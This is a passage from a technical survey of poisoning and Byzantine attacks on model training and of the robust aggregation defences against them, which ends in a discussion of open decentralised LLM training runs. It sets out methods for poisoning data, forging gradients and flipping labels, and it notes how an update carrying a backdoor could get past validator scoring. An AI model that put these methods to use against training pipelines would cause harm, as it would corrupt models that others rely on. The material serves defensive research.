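Recent attacks need less coordination. Under ALIE, corrupt workers have to share their estimates in every round so that they can all send the same vector. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider this unrealistic for phones, because controlling 20% of a million devices would require a botnet of 200,000. In their attack, malware on each phone works alone. It computes an honest update and adds a multiple of a fixed perturbation vector, choosing the multiple based on how the global model has changed from round to round. On six datasets, the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks. The attacker still has to infect the phones, but the phones no longer exchange messages that could expose them.

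Other attackers behave honestly in some rounds and attack in others. The guarantee for worker momentum covers them, since it holds whatever corrupt workers send. They cause more trouble for defences that score workers on past behaviour, and for rules that discard a fixed number of gradients every round, even when no one is attacking. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that needs no estimate of $f$. The server projects all gradients onto the two directions in which they vary most, groups them into clusters, and uses a few workers known to be honest to identify the honest cluster. This defence outperformed the others they tested on two image datasets and one of news articles, but it needs at least two workers that the server can trust completely.

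In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead have the server compute a reference direction from a small trusted dataset. The server pulls each worker's update towards this direction, more strongly the further the update points away from it. They prove convergence with heterogeneous data and a larger share of corrupt workers than is usually allowed. This is possible because the argument that no rule can tolerate half the workers being corrupt assumes the server has no data of its own.

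Mouri and colleagues found that trusted data help against their attack too, but they object that storing clients' data on the server defeats the purpose of federated learning. This objection matters less for a company that trains on its own machines and can vet a few thousand examples. A small vetted dataset may still lack the rare cases, and the server would then pull honest workers with unusual data towards the majority.

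## Whether poisoned data can do what forged gradients do

Poisoned data can never do more harm than forged gradients, since a Byzantine worker can send any gradient that an example produces. How much less harm it does depends on which gradients examples can produce. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, while the gradient of a network with 1.6 million parameters has 1.6 million entries, so pictures can produce only a small part of all possible gradients. That part shrinks further if every pixel has to stay between 0 and 255, and an attacker who can change only labels has just ten gradients per picture to choose from.

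In linear regression, by contrast, a single example can produce any gradient. If the model predicts $\theta\cdot x$ for an input $x$ and the recorded answer is $y$, the gradient of half the squared error is $(\theta\cdot x-y)\,x$. To produce any vector $g$, the attacker sets $x=g$ and makes $y$ one less than the model's current prediction, so that $\theta\cdot x-y=1$ and the gradient is $g$. This works only while $\theta$ keeps its current value, which leaves open the harder question of whether a fixed set of examples can do what an attacker does by sending a new vector at every step.

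### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

It can in at least one setting, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each of $n$ users trains a personal model $\theta_i$ on their own data, and a common model $\theta$ on the server ties the personal models together. Training minimises

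$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L_i(\theta_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$$

where $\mathcal L_i$ is the loss on user $i$'s data and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the common model and the personal models pull on each other. At each step user $i$ sends the server the gradient $2\lambda(\theta-\theta_i)$. The data therefore influence the server only through the personal model, and a user who controls their personal model controls the gradient they send.

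The theorem also assumes a learning guarantee. A user who supplies enough data labelled by some preferred model must end up with a personal model as close to it as they like, whatever data the other users hold. Honest users want this property, since without it they have little reason to take part. But an attacker can "prefer" any model at all, and turn a gradient attack into data in three steps:

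1. Find the gradient $g$ that the attack sends once it has settled, with the common model resting at the attacker's target $\theta^*$.
2. Compute the personal model that sends the same gradient, which is $\theta^*-g/(2\lambda)$.
3. Label examples with that model until the guarantee brings the learned personal model close to it.

Suppose there is one parameter, and ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1. The attacker wants the common model to be 5. At that value, each honest user sends a gradient of $8\lambda$, so the attacker has to send $-80\lambda$ to hold the common model there. A personal model of 45 gives this gradient, and the average of ten 1s and one 45 is 5.

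The theorem covers convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a constant learning rate. A gradient attack that converges can bring the common model to a given target if and only if data poisoning can bring it arbitrarily close to that target. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have the learning guarantee the theorem requires.

For linear regression, one poisoned example is enough. In the case above with $\lambda=0.5$, that example has an input of 40 and an answer of 1,801, whereas an honest user would have answered 40. The input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and the answer in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers could catch the example. The attacker can avoid extreme inputs by sending many examples. In this case, 1,600 examples with an input of 1 and an answer of 45.025 have the same effect, although a server that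 knew the plausible range of answers would still notice them.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the construction on MNIST, with ten honest users who each held 6,000 pictures. The attacker wanted the common model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker can find the gradient to imitate by taking part in training and working out the others' total gradient from how the common model changed in the last step. The attacker then generated random pictures close to the boundaries between digits, because labels there give the most information about where the boundaries should go. The attack achieved the relabelling in full with 2,000 pictures, 3.3% of the honest total. Some of these pictures had impossible pixel values, and a version with only valid pixels worked equally well but needed many more pictures.

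The equivalence also means that a defence against forged gradients works against poisoned data. If the penalty uses the distance $\|\theta-\theta_i\|$ instead of its square, no user can send a gradient longer than $\lambda$, for the same reason that no gradient pulls harder than another on the geometric median. With this penalty, the gradient attack on MNIST failed. Limits on defences against forged gradients also apply to poisoned data. If $f$ of the $n$ users are hostile and supply only data, no algorithm can guarantee that the common model ends up closer to the average of the honest users' preferred models than $f/(n-f)$ times the largest distance between two of those models. For 20 users, four of them hostile, this bound is a quarter of that largest distance.

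The theorem doesn't cover deep networks. Swapping two neurons in a network changes its parameters but not its outputs, so many parameter vectors give the same model, and no amount of data can determine which one training reaches. The theorem still applies if earlier layers stay fixed and only the last layer trains, as in some fine-tuning. But the attacker then needs inputs that the fixed layers turn into chosen internal vectors, and producing those inputs might require a generative model. Even in the convex case, the theorem puts no limit on how much data the attacker needs, and it doesn't cover attacks that never converge.

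### The error that poisoned data can force

Byzantine-robust rules guard against vectors that no real data may ever produce, which could make them needlessly cautious when the only threat is poisoned data. In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that they are not. They consider $n$ workers with $m$ examples each. The attacker controls all the data of $f$ workers and can also corrupt $b$ of the $m$ examples on every other worker. The loss that remains above the minimum after long training is then

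$$\Theta\!\left(\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}+\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that, up to a constant factor, some algorithm achieves this error and no algorithm can guarantee a lower one. As before, $\zeta^2$ is the heterogeneity and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Here the gradient noise $\sigma^2$ is the variance among the gradients of a single worker's honest examples.

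The proof of the first term uses the same kind of argument as the lower bound on $\kappa$, but needs no forged gradients. Take 20 workers and one parameter, with loss $\frac{\mu}{4}(\theta-x)^2$ on an example $x$. Sixteen workers hold only the value 0, and four hold only the value $4\zeta/\mu$. The best parameter is 0 if those four are poisoned, and $\zeta/\mu$ if four of the other sixteen are. The server receives the same honestly computed gradients either way, so in at least one case training must end at least $\zeta/(2\mu)$ from the best parameter, with a loss at least $0.0625\,\zeta^2/\mu$ above the minimum.

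Farhadkhani and colleagues achieve the bound by using the trimmed mean twice. Each worker computes a separate gradient for each of its examples and takes their trimmed mean, and the server then takes the trimmed mean of the workers' results. This guarantee holds even if the $f$ workers send forged gradients, so the stronger threat worsens the best achievable guarantee by at most a constant factor. That constant can be large. For 20 workers, four of them fully poisoned and the rest clean, the proved upper limit is $8\,\zeta^2/\mu$, which is 128 times the lower limit. A defence designed only for poisoned data could therefore improve on the trimmed mean's guarantee by a large factor without contradicting the theorem.

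The formula allows a comparison between a few fully poisoned workers and a little poison everywhere. Take 100 workers with 1,000 examples each, and an attacker who can corrupt 5% of all the examples. The attacker can take over five workers completely or put 50 bad examples on every worker. Suppose the gradients of individual examples have a variance of 100 across the whole dataset. The table gives the two errors, in units of $1/\mu$ and without constants:

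| Honest data | $\sigma^2$ | $\zeta^2$ | Five workers fully poisoned | 50 bad examples on every worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split at random | 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Very different on each worker | 40 | 60 | 3 | 2 |

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that fully poisoned workers are the greater threat in practice, because real workers' data usually differ a lot. By their formula, this is true only where $\zeta^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$. That requires workers to differ a great deal, since individual examples vary much more than averages over thousands of them. A company that trains on one scraped dataset has $n=1$ and $f=0$, so only the second term of the formula applies. This term grows with the number of parameters, because $\sigma^2$ does.

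Poisoned data alone can also cause the slowdown that appeared in the guarantee for worker momentum. When each worker draws one random example per step, the number of steps needed to average out the noise is proportional to $(1+f)/n$ instead of $1/n$, whichever algorithm the server uses. The slowdown disappears when the gradients are exact.

The main restriction is on the shape of the loss. The theorem assumes that

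$$\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2\ge2\mu\,\big(Q(\theta)-Q^*\big)$$

at every point, so the gradient can be close to zero only where the loss is close to its minimum $Q^*$. This excludes the shallow bowls into which an attacker might steer a neural network. Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider only attacks that aim to raise the loss in general, and leave targeted attacks open.

### Pictures built from malicious gradients

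For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) adapted a technique from privacy research. In federated learning, an eavesdropper who sees a gradient can sometimes reconstruct the private picture that produced it by adjusting a random picture until its gradient matches. Bouaziz and colleagues started instead from a malicious gradient and adjusted the pixels of the poisoned pictures, within the valid range, until their average gradient was as close to it as possible. Unlike the eavesdropper, they had no guarantee that an exact match existed.

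They used poisoned pictures to imitate three gradient attacks on a 1.6-million-parameter network for CIFAR-10. The first tries to reverse the average gradient, the second tries to turn it at right angles to the honest direction, and the third is the small coordinated shift from *A Little Is Enough*. Forged gradients, at 1% of the total, reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, under all three attacks. Poisoned pictures at 1% slowed training slightly at most under the first two attacks. The third was far more damaging, and three of four runs with plain SGD and averaging diverged, although every poisoned picture was valid.

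The name of the third attack is misleading here. The attackers chose the shift size that moved the aggregated gradient furthest, and averaging doesn't reject a shift for being large. The poisoned pictures were therefore probably made to reproduce a very long gradient, which would explain why training diverged instead of converging to a worse model.

With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, the poisoned pictures slowed training and made the best result somewhat worse, but the network did not collapse. Validation accuracy peaked at 67.1% after four epochs without an attack, and at 61.2% after 34 epochs when 20% of each batch was poisoned to reverse the gradient. Adam does not protect against gradient attacks in general, since forging 1% of the gradients still reduced accuracy to 10%. Having to send real pictures therefore weakened the attacker considerably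 in this case. A small vision transformer, also trained with Adam, collapsed under the two simpler attacks, but only when a much larger share of the data was poisoned.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tried Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% corrupt gradients. It filtered out nearly all the pictures meant to reverse the gradient when they made up 10% of the batch or less. But it kept more than 90% of the pictures that imitated *A Little Is Enough*, and accuracy fell drastically when these made up 5% of the batch. Attacks did not always succeed even when Multi-Krum kept most of their pictures, and overall it still made the model more robust, though it slightly lowered accuracy when nobody attacked.

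These results depend on how much the attacker could see and do. The attacker knew the optimiser, the aggregation rule and the model's weights at every step, and computed new pictures for every batch. The attacker didn't see the honest examples in the batch but had a separate set of similar pictures. Bouaziz and colleagues gave the poisoner this access because researchers usually let gradient attackers adapt at every step but make poisoners prepare everything in advance. Comparing the two then mixes up the effect of sending data with the effect of adapting. Earlier work with poison prepared in advance had only slightly reduced neural networks' accuracy.

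The experiments therefore show that valid pictures can produce harmful gradients. They don't show that someone who uploads pictures to the web could make a training run collapse, because that person chooses the pictures once and never sees the weights. Even the attacker in the experiments, who could see the weights, had to solve an optimisation problem for every batch, which limited the experiments to small models. Pictures that had to stay within a small distance of a real one did less harm than arbitrary valid pictures, and keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy also limited the damage.

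### Changing nothing but labels

An attacker may have even less freedom. Someone who tampers with a labelling tool, or who works as one of many paid annotators, can change labels but not pictures. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025, revised 2026) examines how much damage such a person can do with a limited number of label changes.

They start from softmax regression, a linear classifier that has one row of weights for each class. If the model gives a picture $x$ the probability $p_c$ of belonging to class $c$, the gradient for that row is $(p_c-1)\,x$ when $c$ is the recorded label and $p_c\,x$ otherwise. Changing the label from $y$ to $c$ therefore adds $x$ to row $y$ of the gradient and subtracts $x$ from row $c$. Let $G$ be the honest average gradient, with rows $G_y$ and $G_c$. The flip reduces the agreement between the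 picture's gradient and $G$ by

$$\langle G_c,x\rangle-\langle G_y,x\rangle$$

The harm from changing one picture's label doesn't depend on what happens to any other picture, because an average adds up the contributions. The attacker can therefore find the most harmful new label for each picture, rank the pictures by that harm, and flip labels from the top of the list until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice of flips works better in a single step under averaging. Their proof doesn't cover a whole run, where a less harmful flip now might allow a more harmful one later.

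On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier and a two-layer network, these flips generally did more damage than the same number of random ones, and changing 5% of labels was enough to reduce accuracy noticeably. For a fixed number of flips, an attacker did better with access to more pictures. An attacker who can reach half the batch and flip a tenth of those labels does more harm than one who can reach 5% of the batch and flip them all. Both change 5% of the labels, but the first has ten times as many pictures to choose from.

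The flips also got past the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, even though the attackers had optimised them against averaging. On the two-layer network, the damage approached that of *A Little Is Enough* with forged gradients. The comparison somewhat favours label flipping, because it matches the share of flipped labels with the share of workers who send forgeries, and an attacker who flips only some of the labels within reach has access to a larger share of the data than the share flipped. The trimmed mean also removed only the top and bottom 10% of values, while corrupt shares ran from 5% to 45%, so most tests were beyond what that setting could handle.

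Checking the length of gradients would not have exposed the attacker in these tests, because the attacker's gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than those of honest workers. The difference may depend on how confident the model is. With two classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 produces equally long gradients for the right and wrong labels, but at 0.9 the wrong label's gradient is nine times as long. As in the experiments with poisoned pictures, the attacker could read the model's parameters and gradients and choose new label flips at every step.

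### When a plain average does better

The usual argument against averaging, that one worker can send a vector of any length, does not apply when the attacker can only change labels. In softmax regression, the gradient from a picture $x$ is never longer than $2\|x\|$, whatever its label. If $f$ of $n$ workers are poisoned, and their gradients are at most a distance $A$ from the honest average, they can shift the average by at most $\frac fn A$.

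Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, compared this shift with the errors of robust rules. Those rules depend on how far honest gradients differ from one another, which Peng and colleagues measure by $\xi$, the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. When workers hold very different data, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, since a worker who has only pictures of the digit 3 already sends a gradient far from the average. The squared gradient that remains after long training is then, without constants:

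| Rule | Remaining squared gradient | With 10% of workers poisoned | With 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $(f/n)^2\,\xi^2$ | $0.01\,\xi^2$ | $0.16\,\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $(f/n)^2\,\xi^2/(1-2f/n)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ | $4\,\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $(f/n)\,\xi^2$ | $0.1\,\xi^2$ | $0.4\,\xi^2$ |

Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error of lower order than $(f/n)^2\min(A,\xi)^2$, so averaging is optimal here up to constant factors. This is consistent with the earlier limit of $(f/n)\,\zeta^2$ because $\zeta^2$ averages the squared distances over honest workers, while $\xi^2$ is the largest of them. In the worst case for the server, a few honest workers hold data unlike everyone else's, which makes $\xi^2$ much larger than $\zeta^2$.

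They trained a two-layer network on MNIST with ten workers, one of which flipped each label $k$ to $9-k$, and varied how unevenly the digits were spread among the workers. LFighter, the last rule in the table, was designed to defend against label flipping. It groups the gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

| Digits across workers | Poisoned worker's labels | Average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | LFighter |
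|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | all flipped | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Uneven | all flipped | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
| Extremely uneven | none flipped | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| Extremely uneven | all flipped | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 81.6% |

With extremely uneven data and no poison, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 points below averaging, and it scored lower even than averaging under attack. But with moderately uneven data, LFighter lost almost nothing and beat averaging by 11 points. When the workers' data were alike, the rules hardly differed on this network, but averaging was clearly the worst in softmax regression. Averaging therefore has an advantage only when workers' data are very different, and even then it lost nearly ten points when a single worker was poisoned.

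Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when honest data are very heterogeneous or when the poisoned labels disturb the gradients no more than differences among honest data do. The operator has to be sure that attackers can change only labels, because an attacker who controls the pixels and sees the weights can make training diverge.

The same advantage appears in training without a server, where each participant averages models with its neighbours in a network. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error of a weighted average depends on the poisoned share of the whole network, whereas the error of a robust rule depends on the poisoned share among each participant's neighbours. One poisoned participant among ten is 10% of the network, but an honest participant with only two neighbours combines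 three models, including its own, so the poisoned one can be a third of them. In one test, each of ten participants held pictures of a single digit, and one of them flipped its labels. The weighted average did about equally well in both network layouts tested, but five robust rules fell well behind it in one of them. Robust rules have particular trouble when honest participants can reach one another only through a poisoned one, because excluding its model also cuts off the only route by which they could learn about one another's digits.

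## Using robust aggregation in real training runs

A company that trains on its own machines can usually trust the machines but not all of the data. It can treat each example in a batch as a worker, compute a separate gradient for each one, and combine the gradients with the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum or another robust rule. The theory applies unchanged, but ordinary training software doesn't produce separate gradients, and computing them takes a lot of extra computing resources.

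### The cost of separate gradients

Ordinary training runs a whole batch through the model at once and sums the examples' gradients as it goes, so it stores one vector of $d$ numbers however large the batch is. A median needs all the values for a parameter at the same time. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, one gradient takes about 34 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so 32 gradients take 1.1 terabytes and 256 take 8.8 terabytes.

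Some rules need less memory. For the trimmed mean, the developer can keep a running total plus the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each parameter, and subtract those values from the total at the end. This requires storing $2f+1$ vectors instead of $n$. Multi-Krum averages the gradients of the examples it selects, so the developer can compute the distances one layer at a time, discard the gradients, and then run only the selected examples through the model again, which nearly doubles the computation.

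Damaskinos and colleagues measured the overhead of robust aggregation when the workers are separate machines, each of which computes its own gradient anyway. With no attack, the overhead was 19% for Multi-Krum and 43% for Bulyan, compared with the standard version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They had to change more than the aggregation rule, because TensorFlow let any machine in the cluster overwrite the shared parameters directly. Since the rules tolerate a few garbled gradients, the machines could also use a faster network protocol that sometimes loses data. On a saturated network, this made training six times faster than the standard version.

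A developer can also split the batch into small groups, average the gradients within each group, and apply the robust rule to the group averages. With 256 examples in 32 groups, the developer stores 32 gradients instead of 256. But one poisoned example corrupts its whole group, and the effect depends on how many poisoned examples the batch contains.

### How many poisoned examples land in a batch

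Suppose 1% of a dataset is poisoned and every batch is a random draw from it. A batch of $n$ examples contains no poison with probability $0.99^n$, so about 27% of batches of 32 and 92% of batches of 256 contain at least one poisoned example. The chance of exactly $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{\,n-k}$$

If $f$ were set to the average number, a large share of batches would exceed what the rule can tolerate. To be safe, $f$ has to cover the worst batch of the whole run. The last two columns of the table give the smallest $f$ that keeps the chance of any batch exceeding it in 100,000 steps below one in ten.

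| Batch size | Average number poisoned | Batches with at least one | $f$ needed | $f$ as a share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.3 | 27% | 5 | 16% |
| 256 | 2.6 | 92% | 13 | 5% |
| 2,048 | 20.5 | nearly all | 45 | 2% |

Small batches therefore need a tolerance far higher than the poisoned share of the data. The calculation also holds only if batches are drawn at random. If a developer reads the data in the order it was collected, and an attacker's pages sit next to one another, a single batch could contain hundreds of them.

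If $f$ is too low, the proofs stop applying, and the practical damage depends on the rule. With the trimmed mean, one poisoned example more than $f$ can leave an extreme value in a parameter's average, so the rule protects no better than plain averaging for that step. In batches of 32 with $f=2$, this could happen in about 400 of 100,000 steps. Krum degrades more gradually, because one extra forgery lowers the forgeries' scores only a little. The harder problem is that nobody knows the poisoned share. If it is 3% instead of 1%, then $f=13$ is too low for about 2% of batches of 256, or more than 2,000 steps in the same run.

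If $f$ is too high, training slows down. El-Mhamdi and colleagues express the loss as the number of steps that averaging needs divided by the number that the robust rule needs, when nobody attacks. For Krum this ratio can be as low as $1/n$. For Multi-Bulyan it is about

$$\frac{n-2f}{n}$$

By this formula, Multi-Bulyan needs about 45% more steps than averaging when the batch has 32 examples and $f=5$, but only 11% more when it has 256 examples and $f=13$. Larger batches reduce the extra steps needed for robustness but require more memory.

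Averaging gradients in groups does not avoid this trade-off. With 256 examples in 32 groups of eight, each group has an 8% chance of containing poison, and the same safety standard requires tolerating $f=12$ poisoned groups out of 32. Bulyan can't tolerate that many, since it needs $n\ge4f+3$. The trimmed mean works with $f=12$, but the proven bound on its squared error is about eight times higher than with separate gradients, even though averaging within groups reduces the noise.

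The option with the least overhead would be to use each machine as a group, since each already computes a gradient on its own part of the batch. To take a median across 32 machines, each machine could collect everyone's values for one thirty-second of the parameters and send back the results, which moves no more data than ordinary averaging. But if the machines share a batch of 2,048 examples, each one processes 64, and when 1% of examples are poisoned, an average of 47% of machines have at least one. In nearly half of all steps, at least 16 of the 32 gradients would contain some poison, which is more than any rule can tolerate. A rule that works well against a few hijacked machines can therefore fail against the same amount of poison spread through the data.

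### Rare examples look like poison

The same arithmetic applies to any 1% of the data. Suppose 1% of the examples are in a rare language, and some parameters matter only for that language. Almost no batch of 256 contains more than 13 of these examples, so the trimmed mean with $f=13$ discards their values for those parameters at every step. The parameters then never move, as can also happen with the median. In real networks, most parameters serve many purposes and the other examples' gradients vary, so the rare examples still have some influence on the update. But a rule strict enough to remove the influence of every malicious 1% of the data will also remove nearly all of the influence of an honest 1%.

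Rules that judge whole gradients have a related problem. A classifier's gradients are largest where it gives the correct answer a low probability, so late in training the outliers are mostly examples that the model still gets wrong. Some of these may be poisoned or mislabelled, but others are just hard, and the model has the most left to learn from them. With 256 examples and $f=13$, the version of Multi-Krum with a proven guarantee keeps at most 241 gradients, so it discards at least 15 from every batch, although a batch contains fewer than three poisoned examples on average.

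Dropping hard examples isn't always harmful. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In a preliminary test with a smaller model, rewards barely improved on the full set of mathematics problems, but rose significantly once the team removed the problems that the model solved in more than half of its attempts or in fewer than one in eight. However, the team used a known criterion and could check what it was removing, whereas a robust rule removes whatever disagrees with the majority at that moment.

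### Clipping, and filtering the data beforehand

Per-example clipping shortens long gradients instead of discarding them. The developer picks a maximum length $C$, scales down any gradient longer than that, and averages:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)$$

With clipping at norm $C$, changing one example can move the result by at most $2C/n$. In the earlier five-worker example, one forged gradient reverses the direction of the plain average. Clipping with $C=1$ gives $(0.60,0.15)$, which points roughly the right way but is shorter than the honest average.

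Clipping has practical advantages over a median or Krum. The developer needs no estimate of $f$, and can process the gradients one at a time and keep only the running total. Rare examples still count, though less than they would without clipping. But clipping limits a gradient's length and ignores its direction, so a poisoned example with a gradient of ordinary length passes through unchanged. If a large enough share of the gradients is poisoned, they outweigh the honest ones even after clipping.

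Many large training runs already clip gradients, but they do so after summing them over the batch. Jaghouar and colleagues did this in the INTELLECT-2 run to keep training stable. Clipping the sum limits the size of a bad step but doesn't change its direction, which poisoned gradients have already influenced.

Tests suggest that clipping and filtering fail in different ways. In the label-flipping tests by Peng and colleagues, centred clipping did no better than averaging on moderately uneven data, probably because wrong labels produce gradients of fairly normal length. LFighter, which discards a suspicious cluster of gradients, did far better there, but it lost more accuracy than clipping when the data were extremely uneven and there was no attack. When Bouaziz and colleagues applied Multi-Krum to the gradients of individual images, as a developer would, it stopped one kind of attack and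 missed another.

Filtering the data before training avoids most of the extra computation, because it happens only once. It can also use information that gradients don't contain, such as where a document came from and how many near-copies of it exist. Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poison but wrongly removes 1% of the clean examples. Slightly more than half of the examples it removes are clean, but only about 0.1% of the remaining data is poisoned. In batches of 256, the $f$ needed for the same safety standard then falls from 13 to 5, so filtering helps even when a robust rule is still needed.

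A filter can also discard rare examples, especially if its model of normal text was trained on common text. But the developer can read a sample of the rejected documents and correct the filter. This is much harder to do for gradients that an aggregation rule discards at every step. The main limit of filtering is that an attacker can write documents to pass the filter, and a document that looks ordinary may still have a harmful gradient.

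### Training with strangers

The original 2017 assumption that some workers are hostile is literally true when models are trained over the public internet on machines owned by many different people, as several groups have done with language models since late 2024. The early runs avoided the problem by choosing the participants. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained with the help of 30 independent compute providers. Nous Research trained a 40-billion-parameter model on its Psyche network, and said when it announced Psyche that it would screen compute providers for the test phase. According to LambdaClass, a partner company, some machines on the network also act as witnesses that verify which results have arrived, and training pauses if too few witnesses remain.

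The robust rules all assume that fewer than half the workers are hostile, but nothing guarantees this when anyone can join a run, because one attacker can register many times. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system called Gauntlet and presents a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with it. Participants train on their own hardware, submit updates and earn cryptocurrency. Payment rises with the square of the gap between a participant's score and the lowest score, so ten machines working as one participant should earn more than the same machines registered as ten participants. This deters people who want money from registering many times, but a saboteur may not care about the payment.

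Gauntlet's main defence is to test the updates. A trusted validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small random sample of text. It also compares this with the fall on data assigned to that participant, which exposes people who copy someone else's update instead of training. The validator tests only five participants per round and turns the results into a long-term ranking. The run uses the updates from the 15 highest-ranked participants.

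The aggregation rule is simple. The system rescales every selected update to the same length, averages them, and moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction of the average's sign. Lidin and colleagues say that more sophisticated Byzantine-resilient methods either add significant overhead or slow convergence. They found that equalising the lengths greatly reduced the influence of bad participants and didn't affect convergence in a simulation where everyone cooperated. They acknowledge that the system is still vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scoring misses, and to a single harmful update sent before the sender's score falls.

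The same approach worked at a much larger scale in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). At least 70 participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Anyone could join, but participants were expected to have at least eight high-end Nvidia chips each. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of those updates were used, so about 31% were wasted. Some of this waste was deliberate, because the system keeps spare participants ready to replace any who leave. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computation. On several standard tests, the finished model matched Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, but it fell somewhat short on others.

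Covenant-72B scales the updates relative to their median length, which prevents one participant from dominating a round. With 17 updates of equal length, though, each still supplies about 6% of the total. An attacker would need nine of the 17 places for a majority. At the minimum of eight chips each, that is 72 chips, which a company or a government could afford. The attacker's updates would also have to score well, which rules out crude sabotage. But an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text while planting a backdoor could pass the test, because a random sample of text is unlikely to contain the trigger.

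Lidin and colleagues call this the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026) disputes the claim in a press release, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile.

INTELLECT-2 instead used trusted machines to compute every gradient and update, while volunteers only generated the model's attempts at problems, so an attacker could only poison the data. Each volunteer's software also produced a compact record of the model's internal values as it generated text, which slowed generation by about 1%. A validator could recompute those values up to 100 times faster than the volunteer had generated the text, and checking usually took less than a minute. Volunteers could not pick their own problems, and anyone whose work failed the checks was penalised and removed. However, the listed checks test only whether the rewards volunteers reported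 fall within set limits, so a false but plausible reward might get through.

The approach suits reinforcement learning because generating the attempts used about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. Ordinary pretraining has no such step to hand over, since nearly all of its computation goes into gradients.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most open division of labour so far, with 330 contributed machines training an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. The system splits the model into seven consecutive parts and gives each machine one. Machines with the same part train separately and periodically average their parameters, giving more weight to those that have processed more examples. This averaging is linear, so by the 2017 result a single contributor who could send arbitrary values would control the average for the parameters being exchanged.

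Agora tries to keep such contributors out. An admission server checks that each machine runs an unmodified copy of the software, then issues a signed credential that expires unless the operator renews it. Only the operator's own machines compute the averages. These measures protect against careless or unsophisticated participants, but a machine's owner has many ways to tamper with the software it runs. Splitting the model across machines also creates a weakness that no aggregation rule covers. A corrupt machine in the middle of the model can pass false values to the parts that follow, causing the honest machines there to compute wrong gradients. The run was 63% as efficient as a comparable data centre, but the shortfall reflects every overhead of working over the internet, not just the checks.

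Another option is to verify the computation itself. Gensyn's *Verde* checks machine-learning work done on untrusted machines, using software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. This check would catch a forged gradient but not one computed correctly from poisoned data, so verification reduces a gradient attack to data poisoning, as INTELLECT-2 did. Lidin and colleagues also object that exact verification forbids useful deviations, such as a participant training on more data than required.

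### What leading developers do

No leading developer is publicly known to use robust aggregation in its main training runs, although the companies publish little about their methods. Avraham and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which every copy of the model exchanges gradients at each step and applies the same update. They give the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, trained on 16,384 chips. Its training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty chips or memory. Developers handle these failures by saving the model often, keeping spare machines and restarting.

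Skipping robust aggregation is reasonable for machines that the company owns. Crashes are easy to detect, and a hostile machine in the company's own data centre is a much less likely threat than a hostile web page. Robust aggregation across those machines would also do little against poisoned pages, which reach most of the machines once the poisoned share and the batch are large enough. Applying it to individual examples would help more, but this requires far more memory or computation and suppresses rare data. A developer with a scraped dataset can defend against poisoning with fewer resources by filtering the data first.

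## How small a poisoned share is enough

Filters miss some poison, so a developer needs to know how much a model can withstand. For simple models the answer depends on their size. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied linear regression and logistic regression (its counterpart for yes-or-no answers) on $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned examples, which are $n-f$ and $f$ in the earlier notation. The developer aggregates the examples' gradients with the geometric median or with per-example clipping. Hoang proved that once

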